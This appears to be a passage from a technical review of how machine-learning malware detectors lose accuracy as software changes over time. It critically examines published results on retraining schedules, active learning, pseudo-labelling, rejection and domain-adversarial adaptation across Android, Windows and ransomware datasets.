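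Class balance can change a measured loss without changing the detector. On Troid, a smaller collection of apps from Google Play, Sabbah and colleagues trained a detector on sequences of system functions from 2019 to 2022. On apps from 2023, its accuracy was 96% and its F1 was 0.49. A detector that never raises an alert would get the same scores if 96% of the apps were harmless and F1 were averaged over both classes:

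(0.98 + 0) / 2 = 0.49

After Sabbah and colleagues balanced the classes, accuracy was 55%, barely better than guessing. They interpret the fall from 96% as a sign of drift, but the detector was probably missing nearly all malware before balancing too. Their balancing method adds artificial apps by interpolating between real ones, apparently in the test data as well, so the balanced scores don't measure performance on real apps alone. On KronoDroid, balancing made scores steadier from year to year but did not remove the decline.

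### Why engineered features lasted on Windows

The Windows benchmark EXE-Bench allows a similar comparison over a longer gap. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 detectors on EMBER files from 2017 or earlier and tested them on files dated from January 2019 to April 2022. They set the alert threshold on the older data, where possible at a false-positive rate of 1%, and kept it fixed. The table compares F1 on files from the training collection with F1 on the newer files, weighted by the number of files in each period. It omits 24 variants, built from four of the networks, whose designs guarantee some resistance to small changes in a file.

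| Detector | Input | F1, training collection | F1, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER model (LightGBM) | Engineered features | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| NGramConv | First 512,000 bytes | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| BBDNN | First 102,400 bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| MalConv | First 2 million bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| ResNet18 | File as a greyscale image | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| AvastConv | First 512,000 bytes | 0.78 | 0.03 |

The EMBER model and MalConv started with the same score, so a test on files from the same period would not have shown which model's score would fall less over time. None of the 24 variants scored above 0.66 on the newer files.

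Ponte and colleagues suggest that a program's headers, which include the list of functions it imports, change less over time than its code. The EMBER features summarise the headers directly, and BBDNN may benefit in the same way because it reads only the start of the file, where the headers are. But NGramConv reads five times as much as BBDNN and did slightly better. It has only about 18,000 parameters, compared with more than a million in MalConv, so a simpler model may also learn fewer details that soon become outdated.

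Ponte and colleagues offer weak further support from a variant that cuts each file into pieces and takes a majority vote among the pieces, which they think gives the headers more weight. With pieces of 32,768 bytes, the size they give as an example, headers that fit into the first piece would have one vote in four in BBDNN but only one in 62 in MalConv. Cutting files into pieces also lowered the score on newer files for three of the four networks, including MalConv, which fell from 0.52 to 0.45.

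The benchmark also can't separate the effect of the features from the effect of the algorithm, because the only detector that uses engineered features is also the only one that uses decision trees. Testing a neural network trained on the EMBER features would settle this. In the Android results, a neural network and decision trees lost similar amounts of accuracy on the same features, which suggests that the features matter more.

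Time explains only part of the EMBER model's loss. The newer files also came from a different source than the training files, and the SOREL-20M test in an earlier section showed that a change of source can hurt performance even when the dates overlap. A change of source would lower scores at once, whereas changes in malware should lower them more each year. The F1 scores of the six longest-lasting detectors rose and fell between periods without a steady decline, so the change of source may well explain a good part of the loss.

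### Passing time or new families?

The best evidence for the first months after training comes from EMBER2024, which uses the same source and labelling rules throughout. Joyce and colleagues trained a LightGBM detector on 52 weeks of files, up to 21 September 2024, and tested it on the next 12 weeks. About 89% of the files were Windows programs, and the rest were Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. The detector caught 94.5% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. They removed near-duplicates only within each week, so some test files may be close copies of training files. A vendor's detector would meet such copies too, but they make the test a weak measure of how well the detector handles malware unlike its training files.

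Drift can be much faster in other data. Sabbah and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which an Android classifier's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

The detector may have done well on EMBER2024 partly because few of the test files belonged to new families. Joyce and colleagues found 75 families that had at least ten files in the test period and none in the training data. Together, these families had 2,709 files, or 0.9% of the test malware. Even if the detector had missed all of these files, its TPR would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Smaller new families and malware without a family name would add to this share.

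It is unclear whether the detector did worse on these families. Joyce and colleagues report that the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was 0.90 for the new families and 0.997 for the whole test. They conclude that performance clearly degrades on new families. But malware made up half of the whole test and less than 1% of the test with new families. Even if the detector recognised new families just as well as old ones, with a TPR of 94.5% and an FPR of 1%, its precision would be 99% on the whole test and 46% on the test with new families. The TPR on the new families at a fixed FPR would show whether the detector did worse on them.

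There is better evidence that evasive malware was harder to detect. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product flagged at first. The ordinary AUC, which does not depend on how common malware is, was 0.954 for these files and 0.997 for the main test. A random harmless file therefore had about a 4.6% chance of scoring higher than a random evasive one, compared with 0.3% for malware in general. The evasive files date from the whole 64 weeks, including the training period, so their age can't be the main reason for the difference, and evasiveness seems to have mattered more than being a few weeks newer.

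### Ransomware

Ransomware research has far less data. *Hierarchical Sparse Neural Networks for Structure-Aware Ransomware Detection Under Distribution Shift* (Nti, 2026) notes that most public ransomware collections have only a few hundred samples. It uses one of the largest, MLRan, which has 2,330 ransomware samples from 64 families and 2,550 harmless programs. The dataset's 483 features come from sandbox runs and include system functions, registry changes and text strings.

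Nti compared a random split, a split by date, a split with no ransomware family in both training and test data, and an "open-set" test that mixes known families with others held out of training. The table gives F1 averaged over the two classes. The hierarchical network, which Nti designed, groups features by type.

| Detector | Random split | Split by date | Separate families | Known and new families |
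|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.987 | 0.991 |
| Hierarchical network | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.984 | 0.993 |
| Logistic regression | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.992 |
| XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.970 | 0.986 |
| Random forest | 0.967 | 0.986 | 0.971 | 0.986 |

All five detectors scored higher in Nti's date and open-set tests than on the random split, although Nti describes degradation in those tests. Only XGBoost did slightly worse on separate families. The detectors also rank differently from test to test, which Nti emphasises, but a difference of 0.006 in a test of about 1,000 samples amounts to around six samples.

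Ransomware may be easier to recognise across families than other malware, because most of it has to find and encrypt large numbers of files. But the collection may also make the tests too easy. About a fifth of the samples have exactly the same features as another sample. The separate-family test keeps ransomware families apart but draws its harmless programs from one shared pool, so it doesn't test how a detector handles new kinds of harmless software.

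The detectors also depended heavily on text strings. When Nti removed the strings from the input of a trained logistic regression, its F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.76. Some of these strings may reflect how the samples were collected and run, which would help a detector on this collection but not elsewhere. Nti doesn't report how many months separate the training and test samples in the split by date, so the result can't be converted to a rate of decline and compared with the Android or Windows losses.

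The number of families limits the evidence more than the number of samples does. A loss as large as LAMDA's would be obvious in a test with several hundred ransomware samples. But the open-set test held out only about 13 families, a fifth of the total. Even if a detector had recognised all 13, and future families resembled a random draw from the same population, the result would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with the detector missing about one new family in five.

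## When should a detector be retrained, and on which samples?

Retraining can recover much of the accuracy that a detector loses as software changes, often with few new labels. In one experiment, an Android detector that was never retrained missed an average of 38% of malware over several years, while one retrained every month on 200 newly labelled apps missed 9%. Researchers know much more about which samples to label than about when to retrain.

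### The retraining loop

To retrain a detector, developers collect new files, choose some to label, train a new version, check it and deploy it. In most experiments, this cycle repeats monthly. Retraining corrects only for changes that appear in the training data, so a disk detector retrained on new ransomware under NTFS would still lack traces from XFS.

Labels are usually the scarcest resource for retraining. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that an average company can review 80 samples a day and that up to 10,000 apps a day reach Google's app store. At those rates, the company's analysts could label fewer than 1 in 100 of the new apps.

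Labels also arrive late. Alam and colleagues point out that sandboxes have long queues and human analysts are even scarcer, so users remain exposed while a file waits for its label. Automatic labelling has delays too, such as the 30-day wait before a file counts as harmless in EMBER2024. Most of the experiments below assume that labels are available as soon as developers ask for them.

Retraining takes computing time and can introduce new errors. Developers can start from scratch or continue training the existing network. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) found in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* that continuing was clearly better for neural networks. They suspect this is because new labelled samples are few and continued training gives them more weight. But giving new samples more weight can make a network worse at detecting old malware, and old methods of attack sometimes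 return. Tests before deployment should therefore include old malware as well as new. Most published tests measure accuracy only on the newest files, so they would not reveal errors on older ones.

### On a schedule or after an alarm

A vendor can retrain at fixed intervals or wait until a drift test raises an alarm. Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared the two approaches in August 2026, using their three tests for changes between batches of unlabelled files. Each of their classifiers distinguished between two families of Android malware, not between malware and harmless apps.

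One family in each pair changed over time and the other stayed fixed, so five families gave 20 combinations. The team tried four types of model on each combination in five scenarios: no retraining, retraining for every batch, and, for each of the three tests, retraining after that test raised an alarm. This made 80 experiments per scenario and 400 in all.

For each batch of 50 samples from the changing family, a new model was trained on the first 30 and tested on the other 20. The fixed family supplied the same 30 training samples and 20 test samples every time.

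The table shows the results for a neural network, which had the highest accuracy when retrained for every batch. Berruz Chungata and colleagues report the share of retrainings that each alarm saved. The last column gives these shares as approximate numbers, based on an average of 91 opportunities to retrain per combination.

| Retraining | Accuracy | Retrainings saved | Retrainings per combination |
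|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | 100% | 0 |
| For every batch | 96.7% | 0% | 91 |
| After a k-means alarm | 94.8% | 58% | 38 |
| After a one-class support vector machine alarm | 94.9% | 65% | 32 |
| After a maximum mean discrepancy alarm | 93.8% | 69% | 28 |

The other models showed the same pattern. The best of the four averaged 84.2% accuracy without retraining, and the worst averaged 93.3% when retrained for every batch. Since half of the test samples never change, the drop in accuracy on the changing family is probably larger than the drop in these averages. If the network that was never retrained made no mistakes on the fixed family, an accuracy of 82.5% would mean that it recognised only 65% of the changing one.

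Using an alarm to cut the number of retrainings from 91 to 32 saves labels as well as computing time. If each retraining needs 30 labels from the changing family, the total falls from about 2,700 labels to about 960.

Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned their models in a way that exaggerates the benefit of frequent retraining. For each model, they tried 100 settings and kept the one that scored best on the test samples from that model's batch. They argue that the tuning was similar in all scenarios, but it gave an advantage on every batch when each batch had a new model, and only on the first batch when the model was never retrained. They also chose the alarm settings in the table by comparing accuracy on the test data, which a vendor could not do in advance.

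A more basic problem is that the experiment included only one fixed schedule, retraining for every batch. Retraining for every third batch would avoid about 67% of those retrainings without any drift test. If that schedule also reached 95% accuracy, the alarms would add nothing. The experiment therefore supports retraining less often than for every batch, but it doesn't show that retraining after alarms works better than retraining equally often on a fixed schedule.

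### Choosing which apps to label

Active learning uses the detector's output to help choose which samples analysts label. The usual method, uncertainty sampling, picks the samples with the least certain predictions. Chen and colleagues tested several methods on the APIGraph collection. They trained a detector on apps from 2012, then each month added 200 labelled apps, retrained the detector and tested it on the following month's apps.

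Compared with the best earlier method, their own reduced the false-negative rate from 14% to 9% and the false-positive rate from 0.86% to 0.48%. In one setting, it matched the earlier methods with an eighth of the labels.

The method addresses a weakness of networks that learn by comparing samples. Most apps in the training data are harmless, so such a network tends to place unfamiliar malware near harmless apps. When Chen and colleagues trained one on two malware families and harmless apps, it put about half of the samples from a third family, admogo, in or near the harmless region. They therefore trained an encoder, which turns each app into a short list of numbers, to follow three rules about the distance between two apps:

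- If both belong to the same malware family, the distance should be as small as possible.
- If both are harmless, or both are malicious but from different families, it should be at most m.
- If one is harmless and the other malicious, it should be at least 2m.

Under these rules, a new family is more likely to end up near known malware. The detector also uses the rules to measure its uncertainty about a new app. It predicts a label for the app, pairs the app with many training apps, and calculates how badly the pairs break the rules. An app that the detector labels harmless but places close to known malware gets a high uncertainty score and goes to an analyst. The analyst has to identify the malware family as well as decide whether the app is malicious, so each label takes more work.

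Later results suggest that a simpler detector can do as well or better. Alam and colleagues compared methods using 50 labels a month on two Android collections, after removing duplicate apps. The first collection has about 2,900 apps a month, so fewer than 2% were labeled. The table shows F1 and the share of malware missed.

| Detector and choice of 50 apps | F1, 2013–18 | Missed, 2013–18 | F1, 2020–21 | Missed, 2020–21 |
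|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, random apps | 79.2% | 24.2% | 62.5% | 47.7% |
| XGBoost, most uncertain apps | 88.7% | 15.8% | 81.3% | 29.0% |
| Chen and colleagues' network | 86.7% | 17.2% | 68.5% | 40.3% |
| XGBoost with ADAPT, most uncertain apps | 89.4% | 9.6% | 81.7% | 27.8% |

With the same number of labels, choosing uncertain apps instead of random ones raised XGBoost's F1 by 9.5 points on the older apps and by almost 19 on the newer ones. One likely reason is that malware is rare in these collections. A random sample of 50 apps would contain about four malicious ones in the older collection and two in the newer.

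The choice of retraining samples seems to matter less on BODMAS, a Windows collection in which nearly half the files are malicious. Saul and colleagues report that BODMAS's creators found random selection about as good as more complex methods. When Alam and colleagues sorted BODMAS files into ten malware families and a harmless class, uncertainty sampling raised F1 only from 73.1% to 73.9%.

Other researchers have also tried to use the apps that remain unlabelled. *CITADEL* combines active learning with training on copies of unlabelled apps that have some yes-or-no features flipped or hidden. *SEED* (2026) tested budgets of 50 to 250 labels a month. On the APIGraph dataset, it found that the type of training Chen and colleagues used gave consistent results at every budget, even with labels for only 20% of the earlier data. It attributes this partly to the dataset's features, which group system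 functions with similar meanings.

### Letting the detector label its own samples

If true labels arrive late or not at all, a detector can train on its own verdicts, called pseudo-labels. Domain-adversarial training also uses unlabelled samples but doesn't need to assign them labels. Pseudo-labels can reinforce an early mistake, a problem researchers call self-poisoning. Suppose a new malware family resembles harmless torch apps, and the detector rates its first samples as 97% likely to be harmless. They enter the training data as harmless, so the next version is even more confident about them and misclassifies more of their relatives, which then enter the training data too. The error can keep growing until someone supplies true labels.

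DroidEvolver, an Android detector that updates five linear models with its own pseudo-labels, shows the effect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016 in *Is It Overkill?*. Its F1 was around 0.6 to 0.7 with pseudo-labels and over 0.8 with true labels. The problem appeared in the first month of testing.

In *ADAPT*, Alam and colleagues try to limit such errors by setting separate confidence thresholds for the two classes. Each month, they calculate

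new threshold = λ × average confidence + (1 − λ) × base threshold

where the average covers that month's verdicts for the class, and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and a base threshold of 0.70 for malware, an average confidence of 0.80 gives a threshold of 0.75. If drift lowers the average to 0.66, the threshold falls to 0.68, so the detector can still learn from some of the changed malware.

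On APIGraph, the best base thresholds were 0.96 to 0.98 for harmless apps and 0.63 to 0.70 for malware. A low-confidence "harmless" verdict is riskier to use than a low-confidence "malicious" one, because malware authors try to make their apps look harmless, while developers of harmless apps have no reason to imitate malware.

ADAPT next creates altered copies of the samples by replacing some feature values with those of other samples in the same class. It keeps a copy only if the current detector still gives it the same label. It then blends pairs of samples along with their labels. For example, a blend of 70% of a harmless app and 30% of a malicious one gets the label 0.3. Training on these blends makes the detector less overconfident, so its confidence becomes a better guide to which pseudo-labels are correct. Finally, ADAPT retrains the detector on the original data, the pseudo-labelled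 samples, the copies and the blends.

The table gives XGBoost's F1 without updates, with ADAPT, and with true labels for retraining.

| Test data | No updates | ADAPT | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2013–18 | 66.5% | 73.2% | 85.5% |
| Android apps, 2020–21 | 44.9% | 57.1% | 68.3% |
| Windows programs, BODMAS | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Windows programs, EMBER | 92.3% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
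| PDF documents | 97.9% | 98.6% | 99.2% |

ADAPT closed about a third of the gap to the result with true labels on the older Android apps and about half on the newer ones. On EMBER, its result was higher than the one with true labels, probably because the training with true labels did not use altered copies or blends.

On the older Android apps, the share of missed malware fell from 42.7% to 22.2%, but the false-positive rate rose from 0.97% to 2.26%. Increasing numbers of harmless apps received the pseudo-label "malicious", especially after four years. A neural network with ADAPT performed better over the whole period, with an F1 of 76.8%, although XGBoost was ahead in the first year. Pseudo-labels are therefore more useful as a temporary measure until true labels arrive than as a replacement for them. ADAPT also needs some later labels, because Alam and colleagues chose its settings for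 the Android apps using six months of labelled data from after the training period.

Scores in this table are hard to compare with those in the previous one. On the newer Android apps, XGBoost reached 81.3% in the previous table with 50 selected labels a month, but only 68.3% in this one when retrained with true labels. More labels should not make a detector that much worse, so other differences between the two experiments, such as separate searches for the best settings, must have affected the results.

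### Learning when to refuse a verdict

Uncertainty sampling and rejection are usually added to a finished classifier. McFadden and colleagues combine them with classification in DRMD, which trains a program through rewards and penalties (reinforcement learning). The program labels each app harmless or malicious, or rejects it and sends it to an analyst. Rejected apps can then serve as new training data.

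A correct verdict earns a reward, and a wrong one costs the same amount. The amount is ten times as large for malware as for harmless apps, because about 10% of apps are malicious. It also grows with the age of the training data:

reward for a correct verdict = ½ × max(1, months since the first training sample) × (10 for malware, 1 for a harmless app)

For malware from month 6, a correct verdict earns 30 points and a wrong one loses 30. If the program declines to give a verdict, the reward depends on the verdict it would otherwise have given. Withholding a wrong verdict earns a tenth of the amount, or 3 points. Withholding a correct one loses ten times the amount, or 300 points. The developers can also deduct a fixed number of points each time the program declines.

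These rewards discourage refusal so strongly that a program with exact knowledge of the probabilities would never refuse. If an app from month 6 has a 1 in 11 chance of being malicious, either verdict has an expected reward of 0, while refusing has an expected loss of 27 points. Yet DRMD refused between 80 and 655 apps a month on average when refusals had no fixed penalty. Its refusals must therefore come from imperfections in what it has learned, although they often removed wrong verdicts.

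In the AAAI version (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), DRMD raised F1-based AUT over conventional Android classifiers by an average of 8.66 points without the refusal action and 10.90 points with it. The 2025 preprint summarises the results differently, with average gains of 5.18 points for verdicts alone, 14.49 with refusal, and 10.06 with refusal and retraining.

The average gain of 5.18 points comes from four tests, in which DRMD's results ranged from 3.7 points below the best conventional classifier to 10.5 above it. The largest gains came in a test with 379 features, where the other classifiers did badly. DRMD's AUT in that test was only 44, compared with 61 on the same apps with 10,000 features.

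DRMD could also fall behind conventional classifiers when given more labels. On apps from 2014 to 2018, with the longer feature list and 400 labels a month, it had an AUT of 73.4, about 8 points below the best conventional classifier. So DRMD seems most useful when features or labels are limited.

Relying on refusals for new training data can also leave a detector with too little to learn from. With the highest refusal cost, DRMD refused fewer than three of the 2014–2018 apps a month, so it had almost no new training data, and its AUT was 53.7. When McFadden and colleagues added uncertain apps to bring the total to 50 labels a month, the AUT rose to 68.2. Some samples should be labelled whether or not the detector refuses them, because a detector that is confidently wrong will not refuse the samples it needs labelled.

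### Adding a family from ten samples

When a new malware family appears, analysts may have only a handful of samples. *FARM*, by Guldemir and colleagues, can add a family without retraining the whole network. An encoder first reduces each Windows file to 32 numbers. It learns from groups of three files: a file a, another file p from the same family, and a file n from a different one. The penalty is

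max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + α)

where D is the squared distance between two files and α is a margin. There is no penalty if the file from the other family is farther away by at least α.

FARM stores new files that lie too far from every known group. Once at least ten of them form a dense cluster, it calculates their average position, called a prototype, and assigns later files to the nearest prototype. After collecting 100 samples of the new family, it retrains the encoder.

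Guldemir and colleagues trained FARM on eight malware families and tested it on eight others, one at a time. Average F1 rose from 0.85 with prototypes to 0.94 after retraining, and the share of samples that FARM correctly assigned to the new family rose from 78% to 89%. For the virus virut, however, that share fell from 73% to 69%.

A new family is hardest to add when it resembles an old one. FARM flagged 84% of samples from the eight new families as unfamiliar, but only 20% of those from the worm vobfus. Vobfus often installs two of the families in the training data, and the encoder placed it close to them. With a prototype for vobfus, FARM found 45% of its samples, and after retraining it found 98%.

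These tests used only malicious files, so they show how well FARM sorts malware but not how well it distinguishes malware from harmless software. New harmless software would also look unfamiliar and form clusters, as do newer versions of known malware, 32% of which FARM flagged as unfamiliar. An analyst would therefore need to inspect at least a few files from each cluster. FARM is also designed to collect retraining samples using its own prototypes, so an incorrect prototype could reinforce itself, as an incorrect pseudo-label does.

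### Whether the features must change too

New apps contain system functions and web addresses that did not exist when the developers chose the detector's features. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested whether retraining therefore requires choosing new features. Using about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021, they retrained two versions of a neural network every month on the previous three months of apps, with true labels. They kept the 20,000 features chosen in early 2015 for one version and chose a new set of 20,000 each month for the other.

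The two versions had almost the same F1 throughout, and the version with fixed features was slightly ahead in later years. Yet the number of distinct features in the apps had grown from about 100,000 to 3.6 million, and only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still occurred in any recent app. Those 2,100 were apparently enough, as long as retraining adjusted their weights. Results on Windows programs from 2017 and 2018 were similar.

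In the DroidEvolver test, adding new features improved F1 with pseudo-labels but had almost no effect with true labels. The test covered only one system over two years, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues call for more work before drawing a firm conclusion.

Their main result may not apply to small label budgets either. Even when they retrained with only a quarter of the labelled apps, they had at least 1,500 for each new version, compared with 50 to 200 new labels a month in the active-learning tests. Where fixed features do work, developers can continue training the network instead of starting again, because its inputs stay the same.

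### Features that need fewer updates

Another way to reduce the effort of retraining is to use evidence that changes slowly. Trident, by Saul and colleagues, combines a decision-tree model based on file features with behavioural rules that a language model wrote from sandbox reports. If the two disagree, the language model classifies the sample from its report. The majority verdict is usually final, and a further rule resolves ties.

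Saul and colleagues set up Trident with the first month of BODMAS data and tested it on the next 12 months, up to September 2020. They compared it with two versions of the decision-tree model alone, one left unchanged and one retrained every month with labels for a random 1% of the previous month's files.

| Detector | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, never retrained | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Decision trees, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% |
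| Trident, never retrained | 96.4% | 0.03% |

The unchanged decision trees did well for about eight months, then began to miss much more malware, including new versions of families from the training data. In the last two months, they missed about 15% of samples from those families. The behavioural rules, with the language model deciding uncertain cases, missed 3% to 7% every month. This fits the usual argument that attackers find behaviour harder to change than code.

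Trident avoids retraining, but retraining in this comparison required labels for only one per cent of the files, or about 66 a month. Trident needs a sandbox report for every file, which can take five minutes or more, and sometimes a query to a language model. Saul and colleagues expect that a real product would handle the easy cases with faster methods first.

The language model may also have learned about the test files' malware families from published reports, because Google trained it years after the files appeared. To check this, Saul and colleagues had a closely related model write rules from 4,307 malicious programs that first appeared in 2026, after its training data ended. The rules caught 93.9% of 589 other malicious programs from 2026, almost the same share as on the older files. This makes memorised samples an unlikely explanation for the rules' high detection rate. But the new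 rules and the test malware came from the same period, so it remains unknown how long rules written today will keep working.

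## Can domain adaptation replace new labels?

Domain adaptation trains a detector on labelled data from a source domain and on target-domain data with few or no labels. In small experiments it has recovered much of the accuracy that detectors lose to drift, but not reliably enough to make labels unnecessary. On Windows malware from late 2024, a detector adapted without any new labels was 82% accurate, compared with 69% to 74% for detectors that were never updated and about 85% for those retrained with labels for every new file. On another collection, the same method was only 53% accurate.

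### Features that hide a file's origin

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe a widely used method. Their network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each input, here a program file, into a list of numbers. A label classifier uses the list to predict whether the file is malicious. A domain classifier uses the same list to guess whether the file came from the source or the target domain. Training repeats these steps:

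1. The feature extractor processes a batch of labelled source files and unlabelled target files.
2. The malware classifier predicts labels for the source files. The training procedure adjusts both the classifier and the feature extractor to reduce its errors.
3. The domain classifier guesses the origin of every file, and the procedure adjusts it to guess better.
4. The procedure adjusts the feature extractor again, this time to make the domain classifier guess worse.

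If the extractor succeeds, source and target files look alike in the new features, so a malware classifier that works on one should have a better chance of working on the other. The whole procedure uses a single loss:

E = average L_y (source files) − λ × [average L_d (source files) + average L_d (target files)]

L_y is the penalty for a wrong malware verdict, and L_d is the penalty for a wrong domain prediction. Both are the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Training adjusts the feature extractor and the malware classifier to make E small, and the domain classifier to make E large by reducing L_d. The weight λ sets the importance of hiding the domain.

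Suppose λ is 0.1, the average L_y is 0.10, and the domain classifier gives the correct domain a probability of 99%, so that L_d is 0.01 for each of the two domains. Then E is 0.10 − 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.098. If new features raise L_y to 0.15 but lower the domain classifier's probability to 50%, L_d rises to 0.69 and E falls to 0.15 − 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.01. Training the extractor to minimize E therefore favors features that hide the domain, even if they make the malware classifier somewhat worse.

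Gradient reversal lets ordinary training software do all this at once. Training a neural network sends a correction signal, the gradient, backwards from the output to the earlier layers. Ganin and colleagues put an extra layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. This layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. The correction that improves the domain classifier therefore adjusts the feature extractor to make the domain classifier worse.

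The method needs no target labels or matched samples, whereas invariant learning, which Kaya and colleagues used on sandbox traces, needs several traces of the same program.

### What the theory guarantees

The method rests on a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it with an extra term for the limited number of samples. Without that term, it is

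target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ*

The source error is the share of source files that the detector gets wrong, which developers can measure with the labels they have.

The divergence d measures how much the two domains differ for detectors of a given type. It is based on how often two such detectors disagree with each other in each domain. If a pair disagrees on 4% of source files and 30% of target files, the difference is 26 percentage points. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair can produce.

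The last term, λ* (unrelated to the weight λ above), is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint model, the single detector for which that sum is lowest. λ* is large if the same features indicate malware in one domain and ordinary work in the other, as scattered disk reads can when the domains use different file systems.

The bound follows from three inequalities. First, the trained detector's error on target files is at most the best joint model's error on them plus the share of them on which the two disagree. Second, that share is at most their disagreement on source files plus ½ d. Third, they can disagree on a source file only if one of them is wrong about it, so their disagreement on source files is at most the sum of their source errors.

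Developers can estimate d without target labels by training a classifier to tell source files from target files. If its error rate is e, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), which ranges from 0 for random guessing to 2 for perfect classification. After invariant learning, a simple classifier could still identify which of two sandboxes had produced a trace in 74% of cases. With equal numbers of traces from each sandbox, the estimate is about 0.96. The bound on target error would then be 48% plus the other two terms. This is too loose to guarantee much about a real detector, though the bound does show why aligning the domains might help. The estimate is also rough because it uses a single classifier, while the bound is defined over pairs of classifiers.

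Developers can't calculate λ* without target labels, as *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out. This matters because alignment can increase it.

### How alignment can fail

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, one number describes each file. Source files are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 belong to class 1, say malware. Target files are spread between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are malware. A detector that flags everything between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no mistakes in either domain.

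Suppose a feature extractor adds 1 to the source values and subtracts 1 from the target values. Both sets then run from 0 to 1, and no domain classifier can tell them apart. But malicious source files now have values above 0.5 and malicious target files have values below it, so a detector that is perfect on the source misclassifies every target file. Alignment has raised λ* from 0 to 1 and turned covariate shift into concept drift in the strict sense. A developer without target labels would see a source error of 0 and a divergence of 0 and conclude that the adaptation had worked.

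Even a detector that is perfect on the source must make errors on the target if their features are perfectly aligned but their shares of malware differ. Suppose half of the source files and 5% of the target files are malicious. The detector flags half of the source files, and because the target files have the same distribution of features, it flags half of those too. Of 1,000 target files, 50 are malicious but the detector flags 500, so at least 450 alerts are false. It therefore mislabels at least 45% of target files, and its false-positive rate is at least 450 / 950, or about 47%.

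Zhao and colleagues prove a more general limit that also covers partial alignment. It is weaker in this example, where it implies only that the source and target errors add up to at least about 10%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that align features and minimize source error "fundamentally flawed" when the label shares differ between source and target.

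In practice the damage can appear gradually. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on one collection of handwritten digits and adapted them to another in which the digits occurred in different proportions. Accuracy on the target rose quickly in the first ten or so rounds and then slowly declined. Accuracy on the source training data kept improving, so someone without target labels would not have known when to stop.

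Zhao and colleagues recommend matching the source and target data on the share of each label as well as on features. If 5% of the target files were malware, for example, developers could weight the source files so that malware made up 5% of the total weight. But they would first have to estimate that share, which is hard without labels.

### Drift over time with a few new labels

*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (2025) distinguishes shift across malware sources from shift over time. Most evidence on adapted malware detectors concerns shift over time.

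Li, Iyengar and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*, combined domain-adversarial training with a small number of new labels. They turned each program into a control-flow graph, in which the nodes are blocks of instructions that always run in sequence and the edges are possible jumps between blocks. A pretrained language model for machine code converted each instruction into a list of numbers, and they averaged these lists within each block to represent it. A graph neural network then repeatedly combined each block's numbers with those of its neighbours, and averaged the results over all blocks to represent the whole program.

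The rest follows the scheme above, with two changes. The malware classifier also learns from the labelled target files, and the team trains the feature extractor with swapped domain labels instead of reversing the gradient. The swapped labels reward the extractor for making source files look like target files and vice versa.

The main test used between 1,080 and 1,618 malicious programs a month from the public feed MalwareBazaar. Malware from March to May 2024 served as the source. The first round used labels for some July files and tested on August files. The second used labels for some August files and tested on September files. The table shows the average F1 score for different numbers of randomly chosen labels. The first two rows give the better score from two earlier graph-based detectors.

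| Training method | 20 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New labelled files only | 57.4% | 67.4% | 69.2% | 71.7% |
| Old detector, trained further on new files | 68.7% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| Alignment by maximum mean discrepancy | 70.5% | 73.7% | 78.4% | 80.5% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 72.1% | 76.1% | 79.2% | 82.4% |

Domain-adversarial training with 200 labels did better than further training with 500 labels. Some of that advantage may come from how the programs were described, because the earlier detectors used different features for each block. The third row is a fairer comparison because it uses the same kind of network and features. The adversarial method gained between 0.8 and 2.4 points in that comparison.

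Li and colleagues also report that 200 labels gave about the same accuracy as labelling 75% of a month's malware. However, the detectors in that comparison learned only from that month, not from older malware, so their accuracy of 77% to 79% is not an upper limit on what full labelling could achieve.

In a second test, the detector classified programs as harmless or as members of one of seven malware families after the families had changed. With ten new labels per class, domain-adversarial training was 83% accurate, compared with 74% for alignment by maximum mean discrepancy and 71% for the better detector with further training. With 45 labels per class, domain-adversarial training's lead over further training shrank from 12 points to about two. Adaptation seems to help most when labels are very scarce.

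All of these detectors were weak by the standards of the field. Joyce and colleagues tested a decision-tree detector on EMBER2024 files from the autumn of the same year, and its results correspond to an F1 of about 97%, far above the best in the table. That detector was trained on millions of files, whereas Li and colleagues used fewer than 8,000 source files, and the malware came from different collections. It is unknown whether adaptation would improve a detector trained on that many files.

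Li and colleagues took all 16,000 harmless files from clean installations of Windows 8, 10 and 11 with common applications, and divided them at random between source and target. Only the malware changes over time, so the results don't show how well adaptation works on new harmless software. They also don't include the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

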